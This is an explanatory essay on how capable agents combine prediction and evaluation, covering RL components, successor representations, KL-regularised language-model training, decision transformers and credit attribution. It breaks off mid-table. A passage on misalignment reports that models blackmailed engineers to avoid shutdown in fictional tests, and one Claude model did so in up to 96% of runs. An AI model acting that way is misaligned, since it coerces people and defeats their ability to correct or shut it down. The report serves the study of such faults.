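# Prediction and Evaluation in Capable Agents: Which Part Supplies the Competence, and Which Part Goes Wrong

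## The parts of a decision-making system

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions and so affects what happens next. Chess programs, warehouse robots, and language models that edit code and operate computers for their users are all agents. To act well, an agent has to predict, which means estimating what is the case and what each available action would lead to. It also has to evaluate, which means scoring the possible outcomes as better or worse by some standard, and then use both to select an action. In people these jobs are not clearly separated, but engineers often assign them to separate components. A researcher can then remove or weaken one component and measure how the whole system's performance changes.

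The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's best-known textbook, bases this vocabulary on the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of step-by-step choice from control theory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) still uses much the same notation for drones, communication networks and language models.

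### States, actions and rewards

A small example from Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* introduces most of the terms. A battery-powered robot collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's *state* is the information it uses to choose what to do at each step, which here is only whether the battery is high or low. An *action* is one of its options, which are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to the charger. A *reward* is a single number that the robot receives after an action. It gets 1 for each can, and −3 whenever the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Strictly, the state should contain everything about the past that affects the future. Two charge levels would be too little information for a real robot, but they keep the arithmetic short.

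The agent aims to maximize the *return*, which is the total reward from now on, not just the next reward. Most versions of the theory also apply *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 one step later. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.8 and the agent should choose it. If γ is 0.4, the later reward is worth 0.8 and the agent should take the immediate 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. For example, with γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

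### The components

A *world model* predicts the next state, or the next observation, from the current state and an action. The robot's world model might give searching on a low battery a 0.6 chance of leaving the battery low and a 0.4 chance of emptying it. These probabilities don't depend on how bad it would be to have to rescue the robot. Technical papers often use the word "model" more broadly. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), for example, defines a learned model as an estimate of the rewards together with an estimate of the transitions from state to state. Only the transition estimate is a world model in the narrow sense. The reward estimate does a different job, even when one network produces both.

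A *reward function* assigns a number to each step or outcome, and so defines success in training. The robot's reward function gives 1 per can and −3 per rescue. Writing such a rule is harder than it looks. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. They place the reward calculation outside the agent because it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

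A *value function* is a learned prediction of the total future reward from a state or an action. Value depends on how the agent will behave later as well as on the reward function. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, each stroke gives a reward of −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still to come. A player who only ever putts needs six strokes from the tee, while a player who picks the best club each time needs three (two drives and a putt). The reward function is the same for both players, but the value of the tee is −6 for the first and −3 for the second.

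A *policy* is the rule or network that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. "On a low battery, recharge nine times in ten and otherwise wait" is a policy. It is the only component every agent needs. Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, notes that a policy alone is sufficient to determine behavior and that a model of the environment is optional. In principle, the value function is optional too, because a designer can try many fixed policies, keep those that get the most reward, vary them a little and try again. An agent can therefore act well without forecasting or scoring anything when it chooses, if training has already built the results of such work into its policy.

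*Search* means considering several possible action sequences or answers before choosing one. The robot searches, in this sense, when it compares "recharge, then look for cans" with "look for cans now". A policy's first guess at good actions can direct the search toward promising options. A guess used this way is called a *policy prior*.

*Pruning* means leaving options unexamined, either because they provably cannot matter or because they look unpromising. Sutton and Barto leave recharging out of a robot's options when its battery is high, reasoning that it would always be foolish. A chess player who never considers giving up the queen, because it looks like a bad move, is also pruning and will sometimes miss a winning sacrifice.

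Each of these parts has a counterpart in skilled chess play. According to Sutton and Barto, a master chooses a move both by anticipating replies and counterreplies and by making immediate, intuitive judgments of positions and moves. Anticipating replies corresponds to searching with a world model, judging a position to a value function, and judging a move to a policy prior.

### The one-step decision rule

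One line of mathematics puts the components together. In state *s*, choose the action *a* that maximizes

Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over every state s′ that might come next. In words, the agent takes each possible next state, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of being in that state, weights the result by the state's probability, and totals. It then picks the action with the highest total.

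| Symbol | What it stands for | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| p | the probability of each next state | the world model |
| r | the immediate reward | the reward function |
| γ | the weight on later reward | the designer, as part of the standard of success |
| V | the worth of the next state | the value function |
| the choice of the maximum | a comparison of the available actions | a search one step deep |
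| the list of actions compared | the options under consideration | the task, less whatever the agent prunes |

Suppose the robot's battery is low. Searching brings in 1.5 cans on average if the battery lasts, and waiting brings in 0.5. γ is 0.9, and the value function assigns 10 to a high battery and 9 to a low one. Recharging earns no reward itself but always leads to a high battery, so its total is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting totals 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. Searching has a 0.6 chance of 1.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.6 and a 0.4 chance that the battery runs out and the rescuers recharge it, which gives −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. The average for searching is 8.16. Recharging has the highest total, so the robot goes to the charger. If γ were 0, it would wait instead, because the immediate reward of 0.5 is higher than the 0 from recharging and the average of −0.3 from searching.

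If the world model were exact and the value function gave each state's exact value under optimal play, an agent could act optimally over the whole future by looking only one step ahead. For most interesting problems, exact values are impractical to compute. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving for their values would take the fastest computers thousands of years. Practical systems therefore approximate the values, and many compensate by searching several steps ahead and using the value function only to evaluate the states where the search stops.

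Another shortcut is to learn a value, written Q, for each action in each state instead of a single value for each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q and needs no world model when it chooses, because training has already built the results of forecasting into the Q values.

### One wrong choice, two possible causes

The rule multiplies probabilities by worth, which makes some errors hard to trace. Suppose an agent has two options. Each either succeeds and ends the task, or yields nothing. Option A has a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth 10, so its expected worth is 9. Option B has a 0.3 chance of an outcome worth 20, so its expected worth is 6. A sound agent chooses A. The table shows how errors in the agent's numbers for B affect that choice.

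| The agent's estimate of B | Chance | Worth | Expected worth | Choice, with A at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | A |
| Chance too high | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | B |
| Worth too high | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | B |
| Both a little too high | 0.4 | 25 | 10 | B |

An agent that overestimates B's chance by a factor of two and one that overestimates its worth by the same factor both calculate an expected value of 12 for B. Both wrongly choose it and lose 3 on average by the correct figures. An observer who saw only the choice could not tell whether prediction or evaluation was at fault. Sometimes both are. In the last row, either small error alone would have left A ahead (0.4 × 20 is 8, and 0.3 × 25 is 7.5), but together they lead the agent to choose B.

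Repeated trials can distinguish the cases. An agent that puts B's chance at 0.6 expects it to succeed six times in ten but sees it succeed only three times in ten, so it can correct its forecast if it learns from experience. An agent that merely overrates the prize sees B succeed as often as it expected, so a longer record of successes and failures gives it no reason to stop choosing B. If the 40 came from a poorly learned value function, further reward may correct it. If the designers wrote 40 into the reward function, more training will only make the agent better at pursuing B.

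### The same parts in a language model

A language model begins as a *base model*, a network that developers train only to predict text. They show it a passage and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. This training treats a helpful continuation and a harmful one the same if both are equally likely in the data.

A base model already has the form of a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the network outputs a probability for each possible action. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of half-finished answers, writes this out as a Markov decision process with deterministic transitions, no discounting, and reward only at the end. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the next state as the old text plus the chosen token, so predicting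 the next state is trivial as long as the model only writes. For the agents in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the state is the whole history of an interaction, and the actions include code edits and calls to outside tools. Predicting the next state is no longer trivial for these agents, because it requires predicting what a tool will return, which depends on the world outside the text.

Developers call this first stage pretraining. Post-training follows, and reinforcement learning is a large part of it. The model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes the score comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on human or AI judgments and used in place of a hand-written reward function. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only people could supply reliable judgments when the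 method was new, but much cheaper AI-made data spread as models improved. In constitutional AI, for example, a model writes pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a set of written principles. Developers then train the reward model on those preferences, as TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes.

For mathematics or code, an automatic check can give a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the probability of a correct answer, so a model that solves seven problems in ten has an expected return of 0.7.

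Training in two stages is current practice. Anthropic (2026) says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, its September release, on large and diverse datasets and then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant.

Evaluation can also happen after training. A *verifier* is anything that checks a candidate answer, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a trained model. A user might have a language model write ten versions of a program, then keep one that passes all the tests. This is a search over answers in which the language model supplies the candidates and the verifier scores them. The same test suite could have been used as the reward function during training.

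A language model has no separate component for forecasting consequences. Whatever it has learned about how the world responds to actions (its world model) is stored in the same weights that produce its next token, and reinforcement learning changes those weights too. Engineers therefore can't remove the world model the way they can remove a verifier.

### Competence and fault

Knowing which part supplies the competence became a pressing problem once successful systems combined so many parts. A strong game-playing system's results alone don't show whether its strength comes from accurate forecasts, good judgment of positions, the amount of searching it does, or a policy that hardly needs the rest. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) wrote in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the diversity of methods had made it difficult to track which components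 drove success, and why. They therefore experimented on a single system, MuZero, which uses a learned policy and learned models of value, transitions and reward inside a search.

*Misalignment* is competent behavior directed at ends that the designers or users did not intend, and the fault may lie in either prediction or evaluation. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, warns that training may accidentally leave them with "mistaken beliefs or flawed values". In fictional test scenarios, models from several developers blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and one Claude model did so in up to 96% of runs. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or whether the behavior came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage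 it. They now think the pretrained model is largely responsible. This identifies the stage of training but doesn't show whether the fault is in prediction or evaluation, because a network that learns to predict human text may absorb people's aims along with their beliefs.

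## Where prediction ends and evaluation begins

Some parts of an agent are easy to classify. A forecast of rain is a prediction, and a rule that gives a robot one point per can is an evaluation. A chess program's estimate that White has a 70% chance of winning is harder to classify because it is a forecast that the program uses to judge positions. Part of the difficulty is that people use "evaluation" for three things: the *standard*, which is the reward function; the *estimate*, which is the value function; and *selection*, which is choosing an option based on the estimates.

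### A test for the boundary

A quantity can be classified by what its correct answer depends on. The correct answer to a pure prediction depends only on how the world works and how the agent behaves. A standard depends only on what counts as success. A value depends on both. It is a prediction because it forecasts a total, but it is also evaluative because the standard determines what goes into that total.

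| Quantity | Does it change if the world works differently? | Does it change if the standard changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each next state | Yes | No |
| Reward function | No | Yes |
| Value function | Yes | Yes |
| Best policy | Often | Often |

A chess experiment shows how much of a value function is ordinary prediction. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a network to predict those estimates, sorted into 128 bands between 0% and 100%. The network received no reward and played no games during training. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the highest-scoring one. With the largest network, it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people.

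Suppose the rules of chess changed only so that giving checkmate lost the game. A world model of chess, which predicts the board after each move, would need no correction. But the network's win estimates would be useless, because they predict wins under the old rule.

Selection is also a separate step, and its rule determines whether a high score counts for or against a move. In the first five moves of its online games, the program chose partly at random, heavily favoring moves with high scores, so that games would not repeat. Only the selection rule had changed; the network was the same. In another version, the network scored positions instead of moves, and the program chose the move that led to the lowest score, because the opponent would play next from that position.

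Reward models are another mixed case, because developers use a prediction of judges' scores as the standard in training.

Caution is even harder to classify. Suppose one option pays 40 for certain, and another pays either 100 or nothing with equal chances. An agent that averages over all outcomes values the gamble at 50 and takes it. A cautious agent might average over only the worst 80% of outcomes, value the gamble at 37.5, and take the certain 40. A pessimist who averaged over all outcomes but put the chance of winning at 37.5% would value the gamble the same way. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, show that each of a broad class of attitudes to risk is equivalent to plain averaging under altered probabilities. However, the cautious agent's altered probabilities depend on which outcomes are bad. Nobody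 could work them out without knowing the agent's standard, so by the test above they are not pure predictions.

### Splitting a value into visits and rewards

For an agent with a fixed policy, value separates exactly into prediction and evaluation. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the *successor representation*, a table M with an entry for each pair of states. Each entry gives the expected number of times an agent starting in one state will visit the other, with later visits discounted.

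The formula takes only a few steps to derive. Let r list the reward for being in each state, and let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy. The reward now is r, the expected reward one step later is Pr, the expected reward two steps later is P²r, and so on. Adding these up with discount γ gives

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I + γP + γ²P² + …) r = Mr, where M = (I − γP)⁻¹

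Here I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The last step is the matrix version of the rule that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) when x is between 0 and 1. M contains no rewards, and r contains nothing about how the world works.

In an example world with two states, A and B, the agent always moves from A to B and then stays at B. If γ is 0.5, an agent that starts at A visits A once, and its visits to B add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. An agent that starts at B never visits A, and its visits to B add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The rows of M are therefore (1, 1) and (0, 2).

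If B gives a reward of 1 and A gives none, r is (0, 1). The value of A is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the value of B is 0 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. If B becomes harmful and its reward changes to −1, the values become −1 and −2, which the agent can calculate from the same M with no new prediction. As *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) points out, an agent can relearn whichever of M and r has changed and keep the other.

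M is not specific to reward. According to *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018), an agent can learn M with standard value-learning algorithms by replacing the reward with a counter of visits. It can then use M to predict the accumulated total of any signal. A robot could use one M to forecast how much power it will use, how many people it will pass and how many cans it will find. These are all the same kind of forecast, and the can total is special only because the robot's standard rewards cans.

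The separation has a limit because M is specific to one policy. Suppose the agent could also stay at A, and the reward moves to A, so r is (1, 0). The old M gives A a value of 1, which is correct for an agent that always leaves. But an agent that stayed would collect 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. As *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes, the best policy changes with the reward, and the new one cannot be straightforwardly derived from the successor representation alone. An agent's M can therefore reflect its old rewards indirectly, through the habits they produced.

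Psychologists can test whether people store these ingredients separately. In the version that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes, participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, and each sequence ends with a different reward. They later see the sequences again from the second stimulus onward, with either the rewards swapped or the third stimuli swapped along with their rewards. They then choose between the two starting stimuli, which they have not seen since the change.

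An agent that had stored only the values of the starting stimuli would choose wrongly in both conditions. One that had stored M and r separately would adjust to the swapped rewards but not to the swapped stimuli, because its visit counts from the starting points would be out of date. One with a step-by-step world model could handle both.

### Splitting a trained policy into a base model and a reward

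A similar formula applies to language models. Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. They maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the base model, π is the model in training, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible policy under this objective is

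π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where x is a complete answer, r(x) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting the formula into the objective turns it into a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π*. That divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

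Suppose a base model gives one of three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.69, gives the new probabilities.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
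|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Less common | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

The rare answer has by far the highest reward, yet with β at 1 it is the least likely, because its starting probability was so low. Halving β makes it the most likely. With no penalty, the best policy would give the rare answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

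An answer with a base probability of zero never appears under this formula, whatever its reward, because zero times any number is zero. Very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training can multiply the odds of one answer over another by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so an answer with a base probability of one in a trillion would remain extremely rare.

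The formula also covers checks on finished answers. A program that discards unacceptable answers in effect multiplies each base probability by 1 or 0. If it rejected the common answer in the example, the other two would keep their ratio of 29 to 1.

Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this view, the standard is at fault if the developers chose the wrong target distribution. Training can also fail when the target is right, if the algorithm does not get close to it.

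The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Although the formula separates the base model's contribution from the reward's, it does not separate prediction from preference inside the base model, which may have absorbed people's aims from their writing.

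### Active inference: preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, seems to remove the boundary between prediction and evaluation. It describes an agent that assigns high probability to the experiences it prefers and acts to make them happen, with no separate reward. For example, a person who strongly expects to be warm puts on a coat when the temperature drops.

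The mathematics behind this is sound. Suppose a good outcome has a reward of 1 and a bad one has a reward of 0. Raising e to the power of each reward and rescaling gives a "preferred" probability of 0.73 for the good outcome and 0.27 for the bad one. Plan X leads to the good outcome 90% of the time, and plan Y 30% of the time. Each plan's score is its average surprise, where an outcome's surprise is minus the natural logarithm of its preferred probability. Plan X scores 0.41 and plan Y scores 1.01. The gap of 0.6 equals the gap in expected reward, so an agent that minimizes surprise chooses the same plan as one that maximizes reward. Rosas and colleagues show that this holds in general.

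But the agent still needs two sets of probabilities, and they should respond differently to experience. If plan X turns out to work only half the time, the agent should lower its forecast of 0.9 but keep its preferred probability of 0.73. An agent that revised its preferred probabilities to match its experience would come to prefer whatever happened to it. The 0.73 is therefore a standard, even though it is written as a probability.

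*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with control as inference, a framework that also treats choosing an action as inference. Control as inference adds a separate variable for success and leaves the world model unbiased, while active inference builds the bias into the model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) says that researchers have largely overlooked how to specify the preferred distribution, and therefore where the standard comes from. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) builds an active inference agent around Dayan's factoring of value into dynamics and goals.

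However, active inference differs from reinforcement learning in more than terminology. Millidge and colleagues show that its objective also includes a bonus for observations that reduce the agent's uncertainty, so the agent explores deliberately, whereas control as inference encourages only random exploration.

### Decision transformers: acting by predicting success

Agents that only predict pose another challenge. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on recorded episodes of games and simulated robot movement. They labeled each step with the total reward that followed it and trained the network to predict the next action. To use the network, they specified a high total and let it predict what an agent about to achieve that total would do. Without a value function, this method was competitive with a leading value-based method on three of four Atari games.

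In this design, the evaluation happens outside the network. A reward function produced the labels, and a user chooses the target. Given a target of zero, the same network would predict the actions of an agent about to fail.

Prediction is also a poor substitute for value when outcomes depend on luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a simple gambling task. The training data contain three actions in equal numbers. One action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but it never returns exactly 1. A network is trained to predict which action preceded a given return, and a user asks it for a return of 1. In the data, two thirds of the actions that returned 1 were the safe action and one third were lucky gambles, so the network gambles a third of the time and averages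 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data would not help, because the network's prediction is already correct.

The fault is in using that prediction to choose actions. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to show that asking for a given return multiplies each action's original probability by how often the action led to that return. This resembles the exponential formula, with a likelihood in place of exp(r/β), but the likelihood ignores the action's other outcomes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), asking for a high return favors actions with a good best case over actions with a good average, and the method finds the best policy mainly where outcomes depend little on chance.

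Control as inference has a version of the same problem. Millidge and colleagues explain that an agent that infers its actions by assuming it will succeed tends to take risks, unless its designers stop it from also assuming that events outside its control will turn out well.

Paster and colleagues solved the problem by grouping episodes so that luck did not determine an episode's group, then labeling each episode with its group's average return. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, performance rose from −0.02 to 1.0 on the gambling task, from 0.8 to 0.99 on the game Connect Four, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. An average return is a value estimate, so the fix restored the evaluation that the method had left out.

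### What behavior alone cannot show

The most serious challenge is that behavior alone is not enough evidence to determine what an agent values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even an observer who knows exactly what an agent does in every situation needs further assumptions to work out its values. They describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner* that turns the reward function into behavior. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, bias and error. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

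The can-collecting robot goes to the charger when its battery is low. All of these explanations fit:

| What the robot values | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Collecting cans | Well |
| Not collecting cans | So badly that it always picks the worst action by its own standard |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule |
| Doing exactly what it does at each step | It takes the highest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual response, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The explanation that reverses both the values and the planning is about as short as the sensible one, because it needs only two minus signs. The fixed-rule explanation is among the shortest. They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation of a human would be much longer, because it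 would have to specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Even a perfectly rational agent would leave some ambiguity about where prediction ends and evaluation begins. In the earlier example, the agent chose between option A, with a 0.9 chance of something worth 10, and option B, with a 0.3 chance of something worth 20. Rosas and colleagues describe a way to rewrite such an agent without changing its choices. Their method multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that grows with its worth, divides its worth by the same factor, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a factor of 1 plus a tenth of the worth, A becomes a 0.95 chance of 5, and B becomes a 0.56 chance of 6.7. The expected worths fall from 9 and 6 to 4.7 and 3.75, so the agent still chooses A.

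Both results assume that the observer can see only behavior. An observer who could also read the rewritten agent's forecasts would see that it gives B a 0.56 chance of success, when the actual chance is 0.3.

The same is true of the language model example. Someone who knows the base probabilities and β can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by dividing each trained probability by its base probability, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β. Someone who wrongly assumed that all three answers started equally likely would get rewards of 0, 0.12 and −1.25. They would conclude that the rare answer was the worst, when it had the highest reward.

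Where no such record exists, assumptions must replace it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, which do not come from observation alone.

An observer who knows an agent's goals can recover its predictions by assuming that it is competent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) considers an agent that accepts many goals and achieves them nearly as often as the best possible agent would. An observer gives the agent either-or goals and notes which alternative it pursues. Because the agent is competent, its choice indicates which alternative is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices reveal the probabilities of events in its environment. For example, if an agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals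 with at least 90% of the best possible success rate, an observer can infer the probability of an event with even odds from its policy to within about 0.11. This works even if the agent has no separate world model, but not if it is competent only at goals it must reach in a single step.

### When the distinction is a fact about a system

Prediction and evaluation are separate parts of a system when someone can change one, leave the other alone, and get the change in behavior that the formulas imply. An agent that stores M and r separately passes this test, as does a chess program whose rules of play and value network are separate pieces of software. The separation is less clear in systems that train a world model only to support value estimates, because the evaluation standard then influences what the model learns to represent.

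If a policy network has no separable parts, beliefs and values may be only a way of describing it, and several incompatible descriptions may fit equally well. Richens and colleagues' finding reduces the number of descriptions that fit agents that competently pursue many goals, because the policies of such agents must contain the predictive information.

A language model can fall between these cases. Its reward function is a distinct part of training that developers can inspect or replace, but experiments are needed to determine whether the trained network retains anything like a separate evaluation. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of "value neurons" tracks expected reward and other neurons track the gap between expected and actual reward. Intervention experiments linked the value neurons specifically to reward, and their positions carried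 over between datasets and models.

This is evidence that identifiable neurons in a language model can encode an estimate of success. The researchers use these value neurons to measure how confident a model is in its answer, which is a prediction of how well it will do by a standard set by someone else. A neuron could encode that prediction whether or not the model's choices depended on it.

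## What it means to credit competence to one part

Even when a system has clearly separate parts, the share of its competence that comes from one of them may not be a definite number. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 essay on genes and environment, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, the number each lays fairly measures his contribution. But if one man prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is a meaningless way to divide the credit, because the wall needs both.

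An agent usually needs both prediction and evaluation to act competently. Forecasting what each action leads to gives it no reason to favor one until the outcomes are scored, and a scoring rule is little help if the agent cannot tell which action leads to which outcome.

A question about what one part contributes can still have a clear answer if we specify what changes and what stays the same. Researchers commonly make four kinds of change.

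| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the part | How much this system loses without it | Its share of the total, or whether another design would need it |
| Replace it with a perfect version | How much its errors cost now | How much the imperfect version already contributes |
| Scale it and keep the rest fixed | How performance responds to more or less of it | Why the response levels off, or what happens at other scales |
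| Swap it between systems | Whether one version beats another with the same partners | How the system would do with no such part |

### Using the four tests

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or weakens one part and measures how much performance changes. The result depends on what replaces the part. A chess program without its evaluator still has to pick a move, so the researchers must replace the evaluator with something, such as random scores or a simple count of pieces. The measured drop in performance will probably be larger with random scores.

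The simplest way to remove a component of a neural network is to set its output to zero. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for analyzing networks, points out that this may disrupt the network in ways that do not naturally occur. If it does, some of the measured loss in performance comes from the disruption. Researchers can instead substitute the component's average output or its output on another input.

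Replacing a part with a perfect version measures how much the agent could gain from improving that part. Suppose an agent solves 90% of its tasks. Its success rises to 92% with a true simulator in place of its learned world model, and to 98% with an exact checker in place of its learned verifier. Errors in the verifier therefore reduce this agent's success more than errors in the world model do. The world model may still contribute far more than 2 points, because without one the agent might fail at nearly everything. The gain from the simulator may be small because the learned model is already accurate enough, or because a poor verifier keeps the agent from benefiting from better forecasts.

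A perfect version of one part can also change the task. A proof checker accepts only formal proofs, so the agent has to write those instead of ordinary arguments. A simulator may reveal hidden information. Hamrick and colleagues note that one simulator revealed when the ghosts in Ms. Pacman would stop being edible.

Scaling a part gives a curve instead of a single number. Suppose a program wins 60% of its games when it examines 100 positions per move, 80% at 1,000 and 82% at 10,000. Searching beyond 10,000 would add little, but cutting back to 100 would lower the win rate by 22 percentage points. The curve alone does not show whether the search has found nearly everything worth finding or the evaluator's errors are limiting the win rate.

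Varying the amount of computation can also show how much more of it one method needs to match another. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs that combine a search procedure for all games with heuristics for each game, which suggest moves and estimate the value of positions. In a simplified form of poker, a perfect opponent would gain less against one of the new search procedures using 50 simulated lines of play than against PUCT, a standard search procedure, using 1,000.

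Li and colleagues also had to deal with what they call credit confounding, in which a mediocre search procedure looks strong because it is paired with an accurate heuristic. They therefore tested all new heuristics with PUCT, and compared each new search procedure with PUCT using the same heuristics. On the 50 games used during development, the new procedures ranked above PUCT about 65% of the time. When both were paired with neural networks trained separately on 17 games, the new procedures ranked higher in only 53% of these games, a statistical tie. The set of games had changed too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the networks, but it shows that an advantage in one system may not carry over to another.

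Replacing one part of an agent shows only how the new part compares with the old one. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with an agent whose planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules all ran on the same small language model. They then replaced these defaults with modules running on the model under test, in all 16 combinations. A stronger default planner would reduce the measured contribution of a new planning module.

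### Why the shares need not add up

Suppose an agent has a predictor and an evaluator, and researchers measure its success with every combination of the two.

| Parts present | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Predictor only | 10% |
| Evaluator only | 20% |
| Both | 90% |

Removing the predictor lowers the agent's success rate from 90% to 20%, a loss of 70 points. Removing the evaluator instead lowers it to 10%, a loss of 80 points. The two losses add up to 150 points, which is more than the agent's original success rate of 90%.

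The measurements are all correct. The parts achieve 10 and 20 points on their own, and the other 60 appear only when both are present. Removing either part loses those 60 points, so adding the two losses counts them twice. Adding the parts' separate scores gives 30, which leaves out the 60.

Epidemiologists face the same problem. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the total number of cases, because removing either exposure would prevent the 21 cases that required both.

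When parts duplicate each other's work, the losses from removing each one separately add up to less than the parts contribute together. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents with completely overlapping roles score 14 points together. Removing any one of them doesn't lower the score because the others do the same work, so the three losses add up to zero, although removing all three agents would lose all 14 points.

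Whether parts seem to interact also depends on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose success is 2% with neither part, 12% with either one alone and 72% with both. Removing either part from the full system lowers success by 60 points, and the two losses add up to 120 points, which is impossible when success was only 72%. But each part multiplies success by six whether or not the other is present, so the parts do not interact when their effects are measured as ratios.

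The problem also arises inside neural networks, where researchers often measure components one at a time and use the scores to choose a group to remove. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that individual scores may not predict the group's effect, because they miss interactions that occur only when several components change together.

### The Shapley split

In the early 1950s, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint payoff among players so that their shares add up to the total. To apply it to an AI system, researchers imagine adding the parts one at a time and credit each part with the improvement it brings. They then average each part's credit over every possible order.

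| Order | Credit to predictor | Credit to evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor first | 10 | 80 |
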